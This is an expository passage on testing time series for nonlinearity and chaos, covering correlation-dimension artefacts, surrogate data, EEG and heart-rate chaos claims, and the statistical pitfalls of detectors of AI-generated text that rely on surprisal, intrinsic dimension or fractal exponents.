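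| Estimate for the random numbers | 2.02 | 2.94 | 4.73 | 7.16 | 8.79 | 12.72 |
| Estimate for the filtered numbers | 1.98 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 4.07 | 4.18 | 4.45 |

The estimate for the raw numbers keeps rising with the embedding dimension, as it should, but falls increasingly short of it because 8,192 points can't fill a 15-dimensional space. The estimate for the filtered numbers levels off between 4 and 4.6. A physiologist who saw the second row without knowing where the data came from could have reported a system with about five variables. A strict reader could have doubted that result only because the straight part of the curve covered about a fourfold range of r for most of the higher embeddings, less than the fivefold minimum Rapp and colleagues wanted.

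Excluding pairs of points close in time didn't remove the artefact. The filtered series had an autocorrelation time of 6 steps, and Rapp and colleagues found no significant change when they repeated the calculation with windows of 6, 60 and 600 steps. This is probably because 15 successive values of such a smooth series carry only a few independent pieces of information, so the cloud of points looks low-dimensional even when the points come from distant times. Comparison with surrogate data did reveal the artefact, because surrogates with the same power spectrum gave nearly the same dimension as the filtered numbers.

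### The EEG claims and what became of them

Babloyantz and Destexhe (1986), in *Low-dimensional chaos in an instance of epilepsy*, estimated a correlation dimension of 2.05 ± 0.09 for the EEG of one epileptic seizure, compared with 4.05 ± 0.05 for deep sleep. They concluded that the seizure followed a chaotic attractor (the set of states a chaotic system settles into) and that this was because brain activity is deterministic. The idea was appealing because it suggested that the brain's activity collapses into a much simpler pattern during a seizure.

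The narrow margins of error don't rule out an estimator that is consistently wrong. The filtered random numbers gave a value close to that for deep sleep, and it changed little over eight successive embeddings. *A comparative study of the experimental quantification of deterministic Chaos* (Destexhe, Sepulchre and Babloyantz, 1988), from the same laboratory, reconstructed physiological attractors in three ways, one of which used several electrodes at once. The results were comparable only when the dimension was below four, which is another reason for caution. The seizure value is within that range and the deep-sleep value is at its edge.

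In *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram* (1996), Theiler and Rapp then reanalysed 220 single-channel recordings from healthy people who were resting or doing mental arithmetic in steps of two or seven. The original analysis had seemed to show low-dimensional behaviour. They made 39 surrogates for each recording and estimated the dimension of each recording and its surrogates in six embeddings. They concluded that the earlier result was an artefact of autocorrelation in an oversampled signal. When they used a version of the algorithm that was less sensitive to autocorrelation and compared the recordings with their surrogates, the recordings looked more like linearly filtered noise.

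Theiler and Rapp also tested whether the dimension could tell conditions apart, and it was poor at distinguishing rest from mental activity. So it failed as evidence of chaos and, at least for this contrast, as a classifier. They left open the possibility that other nonlinear measures, or recordings from several electrodes, could find structure they had missed.

In 1996 Milan Palus analysed two-hour EEG recordings of wakefulness and sleep from five volunteers and did detect a nonlinear component, but one inconsistent with low-dimensional chaos. He proposed a mixture of randomness and nonlinear oscillations whose properties drift over time. The size of any nonlinear component seems to vary with the recording and the test. Pritchard and Stam, in *Nonlinearity in human resting, eyes-closed EEG*, describe an earlier analysis of alpha rhythms, the 8 to 12.5 Hz waves of relaxed wakefulness. It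 classed only 1.25% of the data from 60 people as nonlinear, after a strict correction for multiple tests that makes weak effects harder to detect. In their own recordings of one man, linear models explained over 94% of the variance on average, and nonlinear models did no better.

Pritchard and Stam say that the field had moved from "chaos sightings" to testing whether a simpler random process could be rejected. They say EEG researchers typically used the correlation dimension as an admittedly vague measure of complexity, no longer as a count of variables. Grassberger agrees that estimates of dimension from the EEG are usually misleading, but says the correlation sum can still vary with mental state. At small r it is higher during sleep, under narcotic drugs and during seizures. A statistic can therefore still differ between groups after the original explanation for the difference has been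 rejected.

The evidence for chaos is also stronger in smaller systems. In *Is there chaos in the brain?*, a sympathetic review of the field, Korn and Faure (2003) found convincing proof in axons, single cells and coupled cells, where experimenters could collect long, stable recordings. They described the results for larger networks only as compatible with chaos. They credited the early researchers with sharp insights despite "hasty conclusions and naive enthusiasm".

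### The intrinsic dimension of a text

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to text detection in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, where they proposed that human texts have a higher dimension than machine ones. They passed each English text, about 300 tokens long, through the language model RoBERTa, which turns every token into a list of numbers that depends on the token's context. Each token becomes a point, and the text a cloud of points.

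Their estimator links the points by the shortest possible network of straight lines and measures how its total length grows with the number of points, n. For points along a line, the length soon stops growing. For points on a sheet, it grows as the square root of n. In d dimensions, it grows as n^(1 − 1/d). The program fits a line to the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of n and estimates the dimension as 1/(1 − k), where k is the slope.

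Most human texts in English scored between 9 and 10, while machine texts scored about 8. The formula produces this gap from a small difference in slope, since a dimension of 8 corresponds to a slope of 0.875 and a dimension of 9 to 0.889. Between 40 and 300 points, the network grows 5.83-fold at dimension 8 and 6.00-fold at dimension 9, a difference of 3%. A small bias in the slope can therefore shift the dimension by a whole unit.

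Tulchinskii and colleagues tested their procedure on artificial shapes of known dimension. It was the only one of four estimators to tolerate added noise, and its performance didn't deteriorate when there were few points. They also tested it on artificial texts. It gave random tokens the highest dimensions and a single repeated token the lowest, which is the right order.

These are good tests, but the mathematical result behind the estimator assumes that the points are independent draws. The points for a text's tokens are not independent, because RoBERTa computes each one partly from the surrounding words. Tests on unordered noise can't show how this dependence affects the slope. The early EEG work had the same gap, since the procedure gave the right answer on white noise but not on autocorrelated noise.

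At a false positive rate of 1%, the dimension score still detected 40% of texts from GPT-3.5, 28% from Meta's OPT and 25% from GPT-2. The best of four existing detectors caught 30% of the GPT-3.5 texts, though one beat the dimension score on GPT-2. The dimension score's main advantage was that its accuracy varied less between kinds of text. A classifier trained on Wikipedia texts was 99% accurate on other Wikipedia texts but only 54% accurate on Reddit answers, while the dimension score's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. The dimension score also wrongly flagged 26% of the TOEFL essays that Liang and colleagues had collected, about half the rate of two other detectors.

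Some of the errors seem to come from the estimator. A generated passage of two sentences scored 31, and a one-sentence human description of a road scored 5.6. Tulchinskii and colleagues suspected that estimates are less reliable for short texts and for texts full of addresses and names. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, reversed the signature by pushing the average for machine texts above the average for human texts. Human texts in Chinese and Japanese scored about 7, lower than machine texts in English, so each language needs its own threshold. The detection rates are for generators that are now several years old.

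### Fractal exponents of surprisal

In *A Tale of Two Structures*, Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025) used two exponents to look for structure in the order of surprisal values. The Hurst exponent H measures how long past values influence later ones. It is about 0.5 for a series without memory and close to 1 for a strongly predictable one, such as the same text repeated many times. The Hölder exponent S describes how quickly the autocorrelation fades. Smaller values mean a slower fade and structure that is more similar across scales.

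The researchers built a collection of over 240,000 machine-written articles, each matched to a human one. The generators were Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, and the subjects ranged from news to patents and legislation. The researchers varied the sampling temperature and used seven kinds of prompt, which supplied anything from a short opening to long excerpts from the original. They dropped the first 64 tokens of every article, discarded articles that were then shorter than 400 tokens, along with their human counterparts, and cut the rest to 400. This removed length as a confound.

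The exponents for human text fell in a narrow range, with H at about 0.65, while those for machine text varied widely. Larger pretrained models came closer to the human values than smaller ones. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner suggest that the exponents could help identify some machine texts, but they calculated the exponents for whole collections and do not claim that these alone can detect AI text. An exponent describes the process that generates texts, and one short text gives little evidence about that process.

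Short texts make the exponents hard to estimate even for whole collections. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner estimated the exponents by comparing values separated by gaps of 8 to 320 tokens. A 400-token article has 392 pairs of tokens 8 apart but only 80 pairs 320 apart, and those 80 pairs overlap so much that they provide little more than one independent observation at that distance. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner acknowledge that the short range and another setting they chose for short texts make their estimates less accurate than those in earlier work. They argue that the exponents can still be used to compare human and machine texts because they treated both alike.

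That defence works if the estimator's error is the same for both groups, but the error can depend on the data, as it did for the raw and filtered random numbers. This matters more for H than for S because the differences in H were small. Machine texts had a higher average S than human texts in all five subject areas. Their average H was higher for news, scientific papers and patents, but lower for legislation and Wikipedia. The largest difference in H, for scientific papers, was about 7%, or 0.04 on an exponent of 0.65. H also depended more on the prompt than on the choice of model.

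### A calibration run

To measure the estimator's error, a researcher generates artificial series of the same length as the texts and runs the whole procedure on them with the same settings. Useful kinds include white noise, whose values are independent; autoregressive noise, whose correlations fade quickly; and long-memory noise, whose correlations fade so slowly that they have no typical duration. For each kind, the researcher generates many series and reports the bias, which is the average estimate minus the true value, and the spread, which is the standard deviation of the estimates.

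A simple estimator of the Hurst exponent H subtracts the known average from 400 surprisal values, then sums them in blocks of 8 and in one block of 320. If the average squared total grows as the block length to the power 2H, then H is the logarithm of the ratio of the long-block average to the short-block average, divided by 2 log 40. For white noise, the squared total is on average 40 times larger in the long block, which gives the correct value, H = 0.5.

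The table gives the results to expect for normally distributed noise. In the autoregressive series, each value has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, but the correlation between values 50 tokens apart is below 0.01, so the true H for long stretches is still 0.5.

| Artificial series | True H | Average estimate from one text | Spread for one text | Average estimate from 1,000 texts pooled | Spread for 1,000 texts |
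|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| Autoregressive noise | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| Long-memory noise | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.006 |

An estimate from one text is nearly useless because it varies so much that a text with no memory will often score higher than one with long memory. For white noise, it is also too low by 0.17 on average. Pooling 1,000 texts nearly eliminates the spread but does not reduce the bias for autoregressive noise. The pooled estimate there is 0.65, which is too high by 0.15, about 24 times its spread, and matches the estimate for noise with true long memory. A researcher who looked only at the spread would miss this bias.

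The correlation between the surprisals of neighbouring tokens in real text is probably much lower than 0.9, so the table doesn't imply that the human value of 0.65 is an artefact. With a correlation of 0.5, the pooled estimate would be 0.52, a bias of only 0.02. But a bias between 0.02 and 0.15 is comparable to the differences in H between human and machine texts. A slightly stronger correlation in machine texts could by itself produce a small gap in H. The researcher should give the artificial series the short-range correlation measured in the human texts, then the one measured in the machine texts, and check whether the bias changes.

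Checking the slope at different scales can separate the two kinds of memory. With blocks of 160 and 320 instead, the autoregressive series gives an H of 0.52, while the long-memory series still gives 0.65. The spread with 1,000 texts is about 0.02, so the difference is clear. For the correlation dimension, the software manual page *Takens-Theiler estimator* similarly recommends plotting the local slope against the distance r for several embeddings and checking whether the curves settle at a common level.

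A calibration run also needs a series that has the claimed structure, because a program that reports a high dimension for everything would pass every test on noise. The long-memory noise serves this purpose for H, and the series produced by iterating 4x(1 − x), which has dimension 1, can serve it for the correlation dimension.

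## Testing against surrogate data

Surrogate data let a researcher run the same kind of check on a particular recording, because the artificial series are generated from that recording. If the program gives much the same result for the recording as for its surrogates, the properties they share, such as the average and the autocorrelation, are enough to account for the result.

Oceanographers and economists had already used versions of this idea when Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, made it a general procedure:

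1. State a null hypothesis about the process behind the data.
2. Choose a statistic, such as the correlation dimension or the error of a forecasting method.
3. Generate surrogates that obey the null hypothesis.
4. Compute the statistic on the recording and on every surrogate, with the same settings.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the recording's value is extreme among the surrogates' values.

They wanted to detect nonlinear structure, a more modest aim than identifying chaos. Nonlinear structure is any pattern that a linear process can't produce. In a linear process, each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus fresh random noise, as in the autoregressive series of the calibration run.

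### The rank test

Suppose a researcher has made 19 surrogates, and a low value of the statistic would count against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the recording is another draw from the same process, so each of the 20 series is equally likely to have the lowest value, and the recording has it by luck 5% of the time. If an extreme value in either direction would count, the researcher needs 39 surrogates to keep the error rate at 5%, because the recording then has a 1 in 40 chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest. *Surrogate time series*, a review of the method by Schreiber and Schmitz, gives the general rule that a test with error rate α needs at least 1/α − 1 surrogates if it is one-sided and 2/α − 1 if it is two-sided. A test at 1% therefore needs at least 99 or 199.

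Theiler and colleagues mostly used a different measure to save computing time. They subtracted the surrogates' average from the recording's value and divided by the surrogates' standard deviation, which gives a distance in "sigmas". If the surrogates average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a recording at 4.4 is three sigmas away. Schreiber and Schmitz advise against converting sigmas into probabilities because, unlike ranking, the conversion assumes a bell curve, and many nonlinear statistics don't follow one.

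The test works with a biased estimator as long as the bias is the same for the recording and the surrogates. Theiler and colleagues generated series of 4,096 points from simple linear processes whose estimated dimension should have been 3. The estimates were always too low, and the error grew with the autocorrelation. The estimates for the surrogates had the same error, so the test correctly detected no difference.

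The same property can hide a real effect. Theiler and colleagues analysed the Mackey-Glass equation, a chaotic system with a dimension of about 3. They deliberately sampled it too often and counted pairs of points that were close in time. The estimated dimension settled at a low value for both the data and the surrogates. The apparent convergence was therefore an artefact, and the test found no nonlinearity. When they sampled 30 times less often and left out pairs close in time, the same test rejected the null hypothesis overwhelmingly. A failure to reject may therefore mean only that the statistic was poor.

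### Four ways to make surrogates

The simplest surrogate is a random shuffle of the recorded values. It keeps their distribution but destroys everything that depends on their order. The null hypothesis is that the values are independent draws from one distribution. This hypothesis is too easy to reject for most time series, because any autocorrelation is enough.

Phase randomisation uses the Fourier transform to express a recording as a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The researcher keeps every amplitude, replaces every phase with a random angle, and adds the waves up again. The resulting surrogate has the same average, variance and power spectrum as the recording, and therefore the same autocorrelation. It loses the alignment between the waves, which produces sharp spikes or makes a series rise faster than it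 falls. The null hypothesis is that the recording came from a linear process driven by normally distributed noise.

Phase-randomised surrogates also tend to follow a bell curve, even when the recorded values don't. Many measurements are not normally distributed, so a test can reject the null hypothesis merely because the recorded values are lopsided. Theiler and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting the amplitudes in three steps. They drew normally distributed random numbers and put them in the same rank order as the recording, so that the largest number stood where the recording had its largest value, and so on. They then phase-randomised this series. Finally, they rearranged the recorded values to match the rank order of the result. The null hypothesis now includes a linear process measured by an instrument that distorts values but preserves their order.

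The rearrangement weakens the autocorrelation slightly. In *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* (1996), Schreiber and Schmitz found that this mismatch can make a test detect nonlinearity that isn't there. Their remedy is to alternate between the two requirements:

1. Store the recording's Fourier amplitudes and a sorted list of its values.
2. Start from a random shuffle.
3. Compute the shuffle's Fourier transform, replace its amplitudes with the stored ones, keep its phases, and transform back.
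4. Replace the largest value with the largest recorded value, the second largest with the second largest, and so on.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the order stops changing.

| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | All values | All effects of order |
| Phase randomisation | Average, variance, autocorrelation | Distribution of values, alignment of waves |
| Amplitude-adjusted | All values, autocorrelation roughly | Alignment of waves |
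| Iterative | All values, autocorrelation closely | Alignment of waves |

The last three methods treat the series as a loop in which the final value leads back to the first. If a recording starts low and ends high, the loop contains a jump, and randomising the phases spreads that jump over the whole surrogate as fast jitter. A test can then reject the null hypothesis because of the jitter. Schreiber and Schmitz recommend cutting the recording so that its ends match, and in one example they shortened 1,500 points to 1,350. The problem is likely to affect surprisal, which is often high in the first words of a text because the model has little context there.

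Even the iterative method leaves a small mismatch between the surrogates and the recording. For strongly correlated series, Schreiber and Schmitz recommend first running the test with a linear statistic, such as the autocorrelation at a shift of one step. If the recording differs significantly from the surrogates on that statistic, the surrogates are not good enough. They also describe a slower method that swaps pairs of values until the surrogate meets a chosen list of conditions, which can include a variance that drifts over time.

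### An example with eight words

Suppose eight successive words have surprisals of 3, 2.2, 3, 7.8, 11, 7.8, 3 and 2.2 bits. The series is the sum of a constant 5, a slow wave of height 4 that peaks once in eight words, and a faster wave of height 2 that peaks twice. Both waves peak at the fifth word, so its surprisal is 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 bits.

| Series | Surprisal of the eight words (bits) | Autocorrelation at one step | Largest value |
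|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 2.2, 3, 7.8, 11, 7.8, 3, 2.2 | 0.57 | 11 |
| Shuffled | 7.8, 3, 11, 2.2, 3, 7.8, 2.2, 3 | −0.53 | 11 |
| Fast wave shifted by a quarter cycle | 1, 4.2, 5, 5.8, 9, 9.8, 5, 0.2 | 0.57 | 9.8 |
| Fast wave shifted by half a cycle | −1, 2.2, 7, 7.8, 7, 7.8, 7, 2.2 | 0.57 | 7.8 |
| Original values in the rank order of the quarter-cycle series | 2.2, 3, 3, 7.8, 7.8, 11, 3, 2.2 | 0.38 | 11 |

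Shuffling tests whether the order of the values matters. If the series is treated as a loop, its eight values have 210 different arrangements, and only 3 of them have an autocorrelation of 0.57 or more. The p-value is 3/210, or 0.014, so independent draws are an implausible explanation. Nineteen random shuffles are formally enough for the test, but rejecting independence then requires that none of them reach 0.57, which has a 76% chance of happening. With 99 shuffles, and a rule that the original must be among the top five of the 100 series, the chance of rejecting independence rises to 99%, so the extra shuffles are worth making.

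Autocorrelation can't be the statistic in a test against phase-randomised surrogates, since it is the same in all of them. If the researcher uses the largest surprisal instead, the original will almost always rank first, because the two waves can add up to at most 11 bits and reach 11 only when their peaks coincide at a word. The test will then reject for the mundane reason that surprisal can spike upwards but can't fall below zero, so it never follows a bell curve. The half-cycle surrogate even contains a surprisal of −1 bit, which would require a word with a probability of 2.

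The last row of the table keeps the eight original values, so its largest value is still 11 and gives no grounds for rejecting the null hypothesis. But the rearrangement has lowered the autocorrelation from 0.57 to 0.38. This is an extreme case of the mismatch that Schreiber and Schmitz found. They would next restore the wave amplitudes and rearrange the values again.

### Sorting EEG recordings by brain state

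In the 1992 paper, Theiler and colleagues tried the method on two EEG recordings from one person resting with eyes closed. One showed no sign of nonlinearity, and the other differed from its surrogates by eight sigmas. Even in the second recording, the estimated dimension rose with the embedding dimension almost as fast as it did for the surrogates, so they saw no reason to infer low-dimensional chaos.

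Andrzejak, Lehnertz and colleagues (2001) applied the test systematically to brain activity in *Indications of nonlinear deterministic and finite-dimensional structures in time series*. They collected five sets of 100 recordings, each 23.6 seconds long. Two sets came from the scalps of five healthy volunteers, with eyes open or closed. The other three came from electrodes inside the skulls of five epilepsy patients. Each patient stopped having seizures after surgeons removed the hippocampal formation on one side of the brain, which confirmed that the seizures had started there. One set came from that area between seizures, one from the hippocampal formation on the opposite side, and one from various sites during seizures.

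Andrzejak and colleagues made 39 iterative surrogates for each recording and fixed all settings beforehand. Their main statistic was the error of a forecast made by averaging what followed the five most similar earlier or later moments in the recording. They counted the recordings with a lower error than all 39 surrogates, which would happen by chance in 1 of 40 recordings. They did the same with an estimate of the correlation dimension.

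| Recordings (100 of each) | Forecast error below all surrogates | Dimension below all surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Scalp, eyes open | 4 | 0 |
| Scalp, eyes closed | 9 | 0 |
| Opposite side, between seizures | 14 | 0 |
| Seizure area, between seizures | 37 | 17 |
| During seizures | 89 | 56 |

The counts rise from about the chance level in healthy people with open eyes to nearly all recordings during seizures. The comparison between the two sides of the brain is the most convincing, because it involves the same patients, the same kind of electrode and the same structure. Comparing seizures with the scalp recordings is less convincing, because the skull blurs the signal and the people differ. Each set comes from only five people, so its 100 recordings carry less information than 100 independent ones would.

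The dimension was much less useful. Andrzejak and colleagues could not estimate it for any of the scalp recordings but could for 76 of the 100 seizure recordings. They wrote of "indications" rather than "evidence" because the surrogates were not perfect and because a signal whose properties drift can also lead the test to reject the null hypothesis, although they had screened out the recordings that drifted most. They found no indication of chaos. The test distinguished brain states rather well but did not settle what kind of process produced them.

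### Surrogates for text

A researcher can randomise a text at several levels, and each kind of surrogate represents a different null hypothesis.

| Surrogate | Keeps | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | Word frequencies | The statistic depends only on which words occur and how often |
| Shuffle words within each sentence | Sentence lengths, each sentence's words, the sequence of topics | Grammar and word order inside sentences don't matter |
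| Shuffle whole sentences | Everything inside sentences | The order of sentences doesn't matter |
| Generate from an n-gram model | Frequencies of runs of n words, roughly | Dependences longer than n words don't matter |
| Phase-randomise the surprisal series | Average, variance and autocorrelation of surprisal | Surprisal behaves like a linear process with normal noise |

An n-gram (or Markov) model generates surrogate text by picking each word according to how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in some collection. For a test based on surprisal, a researcher can instead shuffle the words and run the language model again, or keep the text and shuffle its surprisal values. Scrambled sentences are hard to predict, so the first method raises the surprisal of nearly every word, and a test that uses it will reject the null hypothesis for any grammatical text. The second method keeps all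 the values, so the test depends only on their order.

In *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026), Montemurro and Degli Esposti review what such surrogates have shown about long-range correlations, in which the choice of words depends weakly on text hundreds or thousands of words earlier. Researchers measure these correlations with detrended fluctuation analysis, which adds up the series, removes local trends and fits an exponent much like the Hurst exponent. The fitted exponent is 0.5 without long memory and usually 0.6 to 0.8 for natural language. Shuffling all the words lowers it to about 0.5. Shuffling only the sentences also lowers it substantially, so part of the long memory comes from the order of sentences.

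Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti, in *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts* (2012), used two surrogates to find which level of language produces the correlations. They measured a related exponent for sequences of letters, which is 1 without long memory and averaged 1.26 over a set of books. When they shuffled the words, it fell to 1.07. When they kept the word order but scrambled the link between words and the letters that spell them, it fell only to 1.20. They had predicted both results from the idea that the correlations come from meaning and topic. The second surrogate shows that not every disturbance of the letters lowers the exponent as much as shuffling the words does.

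Montemurro and Degli Esposti's surrogate keeps both the word frequencies and the long memory of a text. They generate long-memory noise as long as the text and sort its values. They then assign the text's words to the sorted values in blocks, starting with all copies of the most frequent word, and put the words in the noise's original order. Replacing numbers with words weakens the memory, so they adjust the noise until the surrogate has the text's exponent. Surrogates of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Newton's *Principia* matched both properties. If such a surrogate gives the same value of a proposed signature as the real text, word frequencies and long memory are enough to explain that value, and grammar and argument contribute nothing detectable.

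Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018), in *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*, compared machine text with surrogates of this kind. They trained an LSTM, a type of neural network common before today's language models, on 18 works by Charles Dickens, about 24 million characters. They also built Markov models that chose each character based on the previous 2 to 12, and shuffled the Dickens text. They measured the fluctuation exponent at scales from 100 to 10,000 characters.

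All the Markov texts had exponents close to that of the shuffled text, so dependences of up to 12 characters can't explain the long memory in Dickens. The LSTM texts came closest to Dickens at sampling temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0, so even this small network had learned some of the long-range structure. The exponent varied widely between samples at a temperature of 0.5 but much less at 1.0. It rose again at the lowest temperatures, which Lippi and colleagues attribute to repetitive patterns. These results contradict the claim that human text has long memory and machine text has none, and they show that the size of the difference depends on the temperature.

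Lippi and colleagues' data also show that high-order Markov surrogates can copy long passages of the original text. The longest passage that the order-12 text copied word for word from Dickens was 125 characters, whereas *Oliver Twist* shares at most 45 consecutive characters with five of his other novels. This copying doesn't invalidate the test, but it makes a real effect harder to detect.

### Which signatures a surrogate can test

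A surrogate can test a statistic only if making the surrogate changes that statistic. Methods that only reorder surprisal values therefore cannot test the lower average surprisal that Cekini and colleagues measured in machine rewrites, because reordering leaves the average unchanged. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses the average, variance and skewness of surprisal, which shuffling leaves unchanged, along with features that measure how surprisal rises and falls from one word to the next, which shuffling changes. If the detector did as well on shuffled values, its performance could not come from the "rhythm" of human writing.

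Some detectors use the power spectrum of token probabilities. *SpecDetect* (2025) examines the average frequency of the fluctuations and how evenly their power is spread across frequencies. FourierGPT, which *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series* (2025) describes, relies on human text having less power at low frequencies. Phase randomisation can't test these features because it preserves the spectrum exactly, so a shuffled sequence is the suitable surrogate.

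*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) describes a detector that sorts surprisals into a few levels and counts how often a text moves from each level to every other, based on the idea that machine text jumps more sharply out of predictable stretches. Shuffling the surprisals would test whether these moves depend on order at all, and iterative surrogates would test whether they carry any information beyond the ordinary autocorrelation of surprisal.

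Because a single shuffle is a random draw, *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) averages results over many shuffles and reports their spread. The same precaution makes sense for any of these tests.

### Comparing the human gap with the machine gap

Testing a claimed difference between human and machine text requires separate surrogates for each group. The gap between a text's statistic and the average for its surrogates measures how much of the statistic the preserved properties leave unexplained. If machine and human texts differ in the raw statistic but have the same gap, the preserved properties account for the difference.

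Suppose the estimated Hurst exponent from the calibration run is 0.65 for human texts and 0.68 for machine texts, and someone proposes that machine text has longer memory. Suppose also that the surprisals of neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.5 in the human texts and 0.7 in the machine texts. The researcher makes autoregressive surrogates for each group, matched to that group's correlation. Phase randomisation would not work here, because it preserves long memory along with the rest of the spectrum. With the estimator used earlier, the human surrogates average 0.52 and the machine surrogates 0.55. Each group exceeds its surrogates by 0.13, so the 0.03 difference between the groups comes from correlations between neighbouring tokens and is not evidence of longer memory. If the researcher had compared both groups with the human surrogates, the machine texts would have exceeded them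 by 0.16 and the claim would have seemed to hold.

The reverse mistake is to run the test separately in each group and compare the results. Suppose the average gaps across many texts are as follows.

| | Average gap | Standard error | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Machine texts | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.13 |
| Difference | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.48 |

These results don't show that human text has a structure that machine text lacks, even though the human gap is significant and the machine gap isn't. The two gaps differ by only 0.020, with a standard error of √(0.020² + 0.020²) = 0.028, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. With a p-value of 0.13, the machine gap may or may not be real.

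Andrzejak and colleagues' test rejected the null hypothesis for 9 of the 100 EEG recordings with eyes closed, significantly more than the 2.5 expected by chance, and for 4 of the 100 with eyes open, which was not significant. Comparing 9 with 4 gives a p-value of about 0.15, even if the recordings were independent. These results therefore don't establish that closing the eyes makes the EEG more nonlinear.

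For the direct comparison, the researcher computes the gap for every text and averages the gaps in each group. To test the difference between the averages, the researcher can reassign the human and machine labels at random many times and see how often the reassigned groups differ at least as much as the real ones. All the texts by one author or generator should get the same label in each reassignment, for the same reasons that 6,000 texts counted as 20. In a parallel corpus, the researcher can subtract the human gap from the machine gap within each pair and test whether the average difference is zero.

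The number of rejections and the distance in sigmas are poor substitutes for the gap, because both depend on length. Theiler and colleagues found that the same chaotic system was more sigmas away from its surrogates when the series was longer. If machine texts are longer than human ones, the test will reject the null hypothesis for more of them even when the structure is equally strong in both. The quality of the surrogates can also differ between groups. Amplitude adjustment weakens strong autocorrelation more than weak autocorrelation, so the researcher should check in each group that the surrogates' autocorrelation matches that of the originals.

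In *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language*, Ou, Wang and colleagues ran a surrogate test on human and machine texts. They shuffled each document's surprisal values 100 times and recorded the highest peak in each shuffle's power spectrum. A document had a candidate rhythm if its own spectrum had a peak higher than about 90 of those 100 peaks. They accepted the rhythm only if the autocorrelation also had a local peak at the same spacing.

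The test is designed so that about 10% of documents with no order would have a candidate rhythm. The share was 8.8% for *Wall Street Journal* articles, 10.4% for another English collection and 11.0% for a Chinese one. These shares are close to what chance alone would produce, so they lend little support to the researchers' conclusion that a considerable proportion of human writing is periodic. The share was higher in a small collection of Chinese texts in five genres, with 15 candidates in 50 documents.

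The comparison with machine text is stronger. Valid rhythms, which pass both steps, appeared in 14.8% of real BBC articles and 30.1% of articles that Llama 3 70B had continued from their openings. In a sample of 150 machine articles with a rhythm, 11 contained repeated phrases or sentences. Adjusting for such repetition lowered the machine share to 27.9%. The groups therefore differ for this generator, but a detector that used this difference would catch about 30% of the machine articles and wrongly flag about 15% of the human ones.

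It is less clear whether the difference is one of rhythm. The shuffles represent independent draws, but slow drifts in surprisal also add power at low frequencies, where most of the extra machine rhythms lie, at spacings above 50 tokens. Requiring a peak in the autocorrelation removes some of these cases but probably not all. Autoregressive surrogates that match each article's short-range correlation would better separate rhythm from drift.

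## What a rejected null hypothesis shows: the heart-rate chaos dispute

When a series differs from its surrogates, the researcher can reject one explanation for it, but several others usually remain. Researchers argued for decades about whether the case for chaos in the heartbeat rested on choosing the most interesting of these without ruling out the rest.

The time between a healthy heart's beats varies. It might be 0.85 seconds, then 0.91, then 0.88, and physicians call this heart rate variability. In *Is the normal heart a periodic oscillator?*, Babloyantz and Destexhe (1988) applied seven methods to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, from four healthy people. All seven methods indicated that the heart is not a perfect oscillator. Babloyantz and Destexhe concluded that its activity comes from deterministic chaos with a correlation dimension between 3.6 and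 5.2.

The seven methods gave good evidence that the heart isn't perfectly regular, but random disturbances would also make a regular heart irregular. The dimension doesn't establish chaos either, because Rapp and colleagues got values in the same range from filtered random numbers.

Physiologists had long relied on homeostasis, the principle that the body keeps itself in a stable state and fluctuates only when something outside disturbs it. In *Is the normal heartbeat chaotic or homeostatic?*, Goldberger (1991) argued that nonlinear systems can generate variability of their own, called chaos, and that people may lose complex variability as they age and before sudden cardiac death. He made one claim about a mechanism (chaos) and another about a marker (complexity falls in illness), and the marker could be useful even if the mechanism were wrong.

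In 1994, Kanters and colleagues reported a lack of evidence for low-dimensional chaos, and in 1999 Costa and colleagues reported no evidence of chaos in either healthy people or heart-transplant patients. Wu, Arzeno and colleagues (2009), in *Chaotic Signatures of Heart Rate Variability and Its Power Spectrum*, cite both papers among repeated failures to detect chaos, and blame methods that could not detect it in noisy data. This was a reasonable reply, since a poor statistic had failed to detect the nonlinearity of the Mackey-Glass equation.

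### Noise titration

Barahona and Poon developed a more sensitive test, which they named after the chemist's method of adding alkali to an acid until an indicator changes colour. Noise titration works as follows:

1. Fit linear models, which predict each value from a weighted sum of earlier values.
2. Fit nonlinear models, which also use squares and products of earlier values.
3. Test whether the best nonlinear model predicts significantly better than the best linear one.
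4. If it does, add random noise to the data and repeat the comparison, increasing the noise until the nonlinear model loses its advantage.
5. Report the noise added by then, as a percentage of the signal's power. This is the noise limit.

The series made by repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x) illustrates the titration. A linear model can't predict any of the variation in this series from the previous value, but a model with a squared term predicts all of it. If a researcher adds normally distributed noise with k times the power of the signal, the model with the squared term predicts 1/[(1 + k)(1 + 8k + 4k²)] of the variation.

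| Added noise (% of signal power) | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation the linear model predicts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
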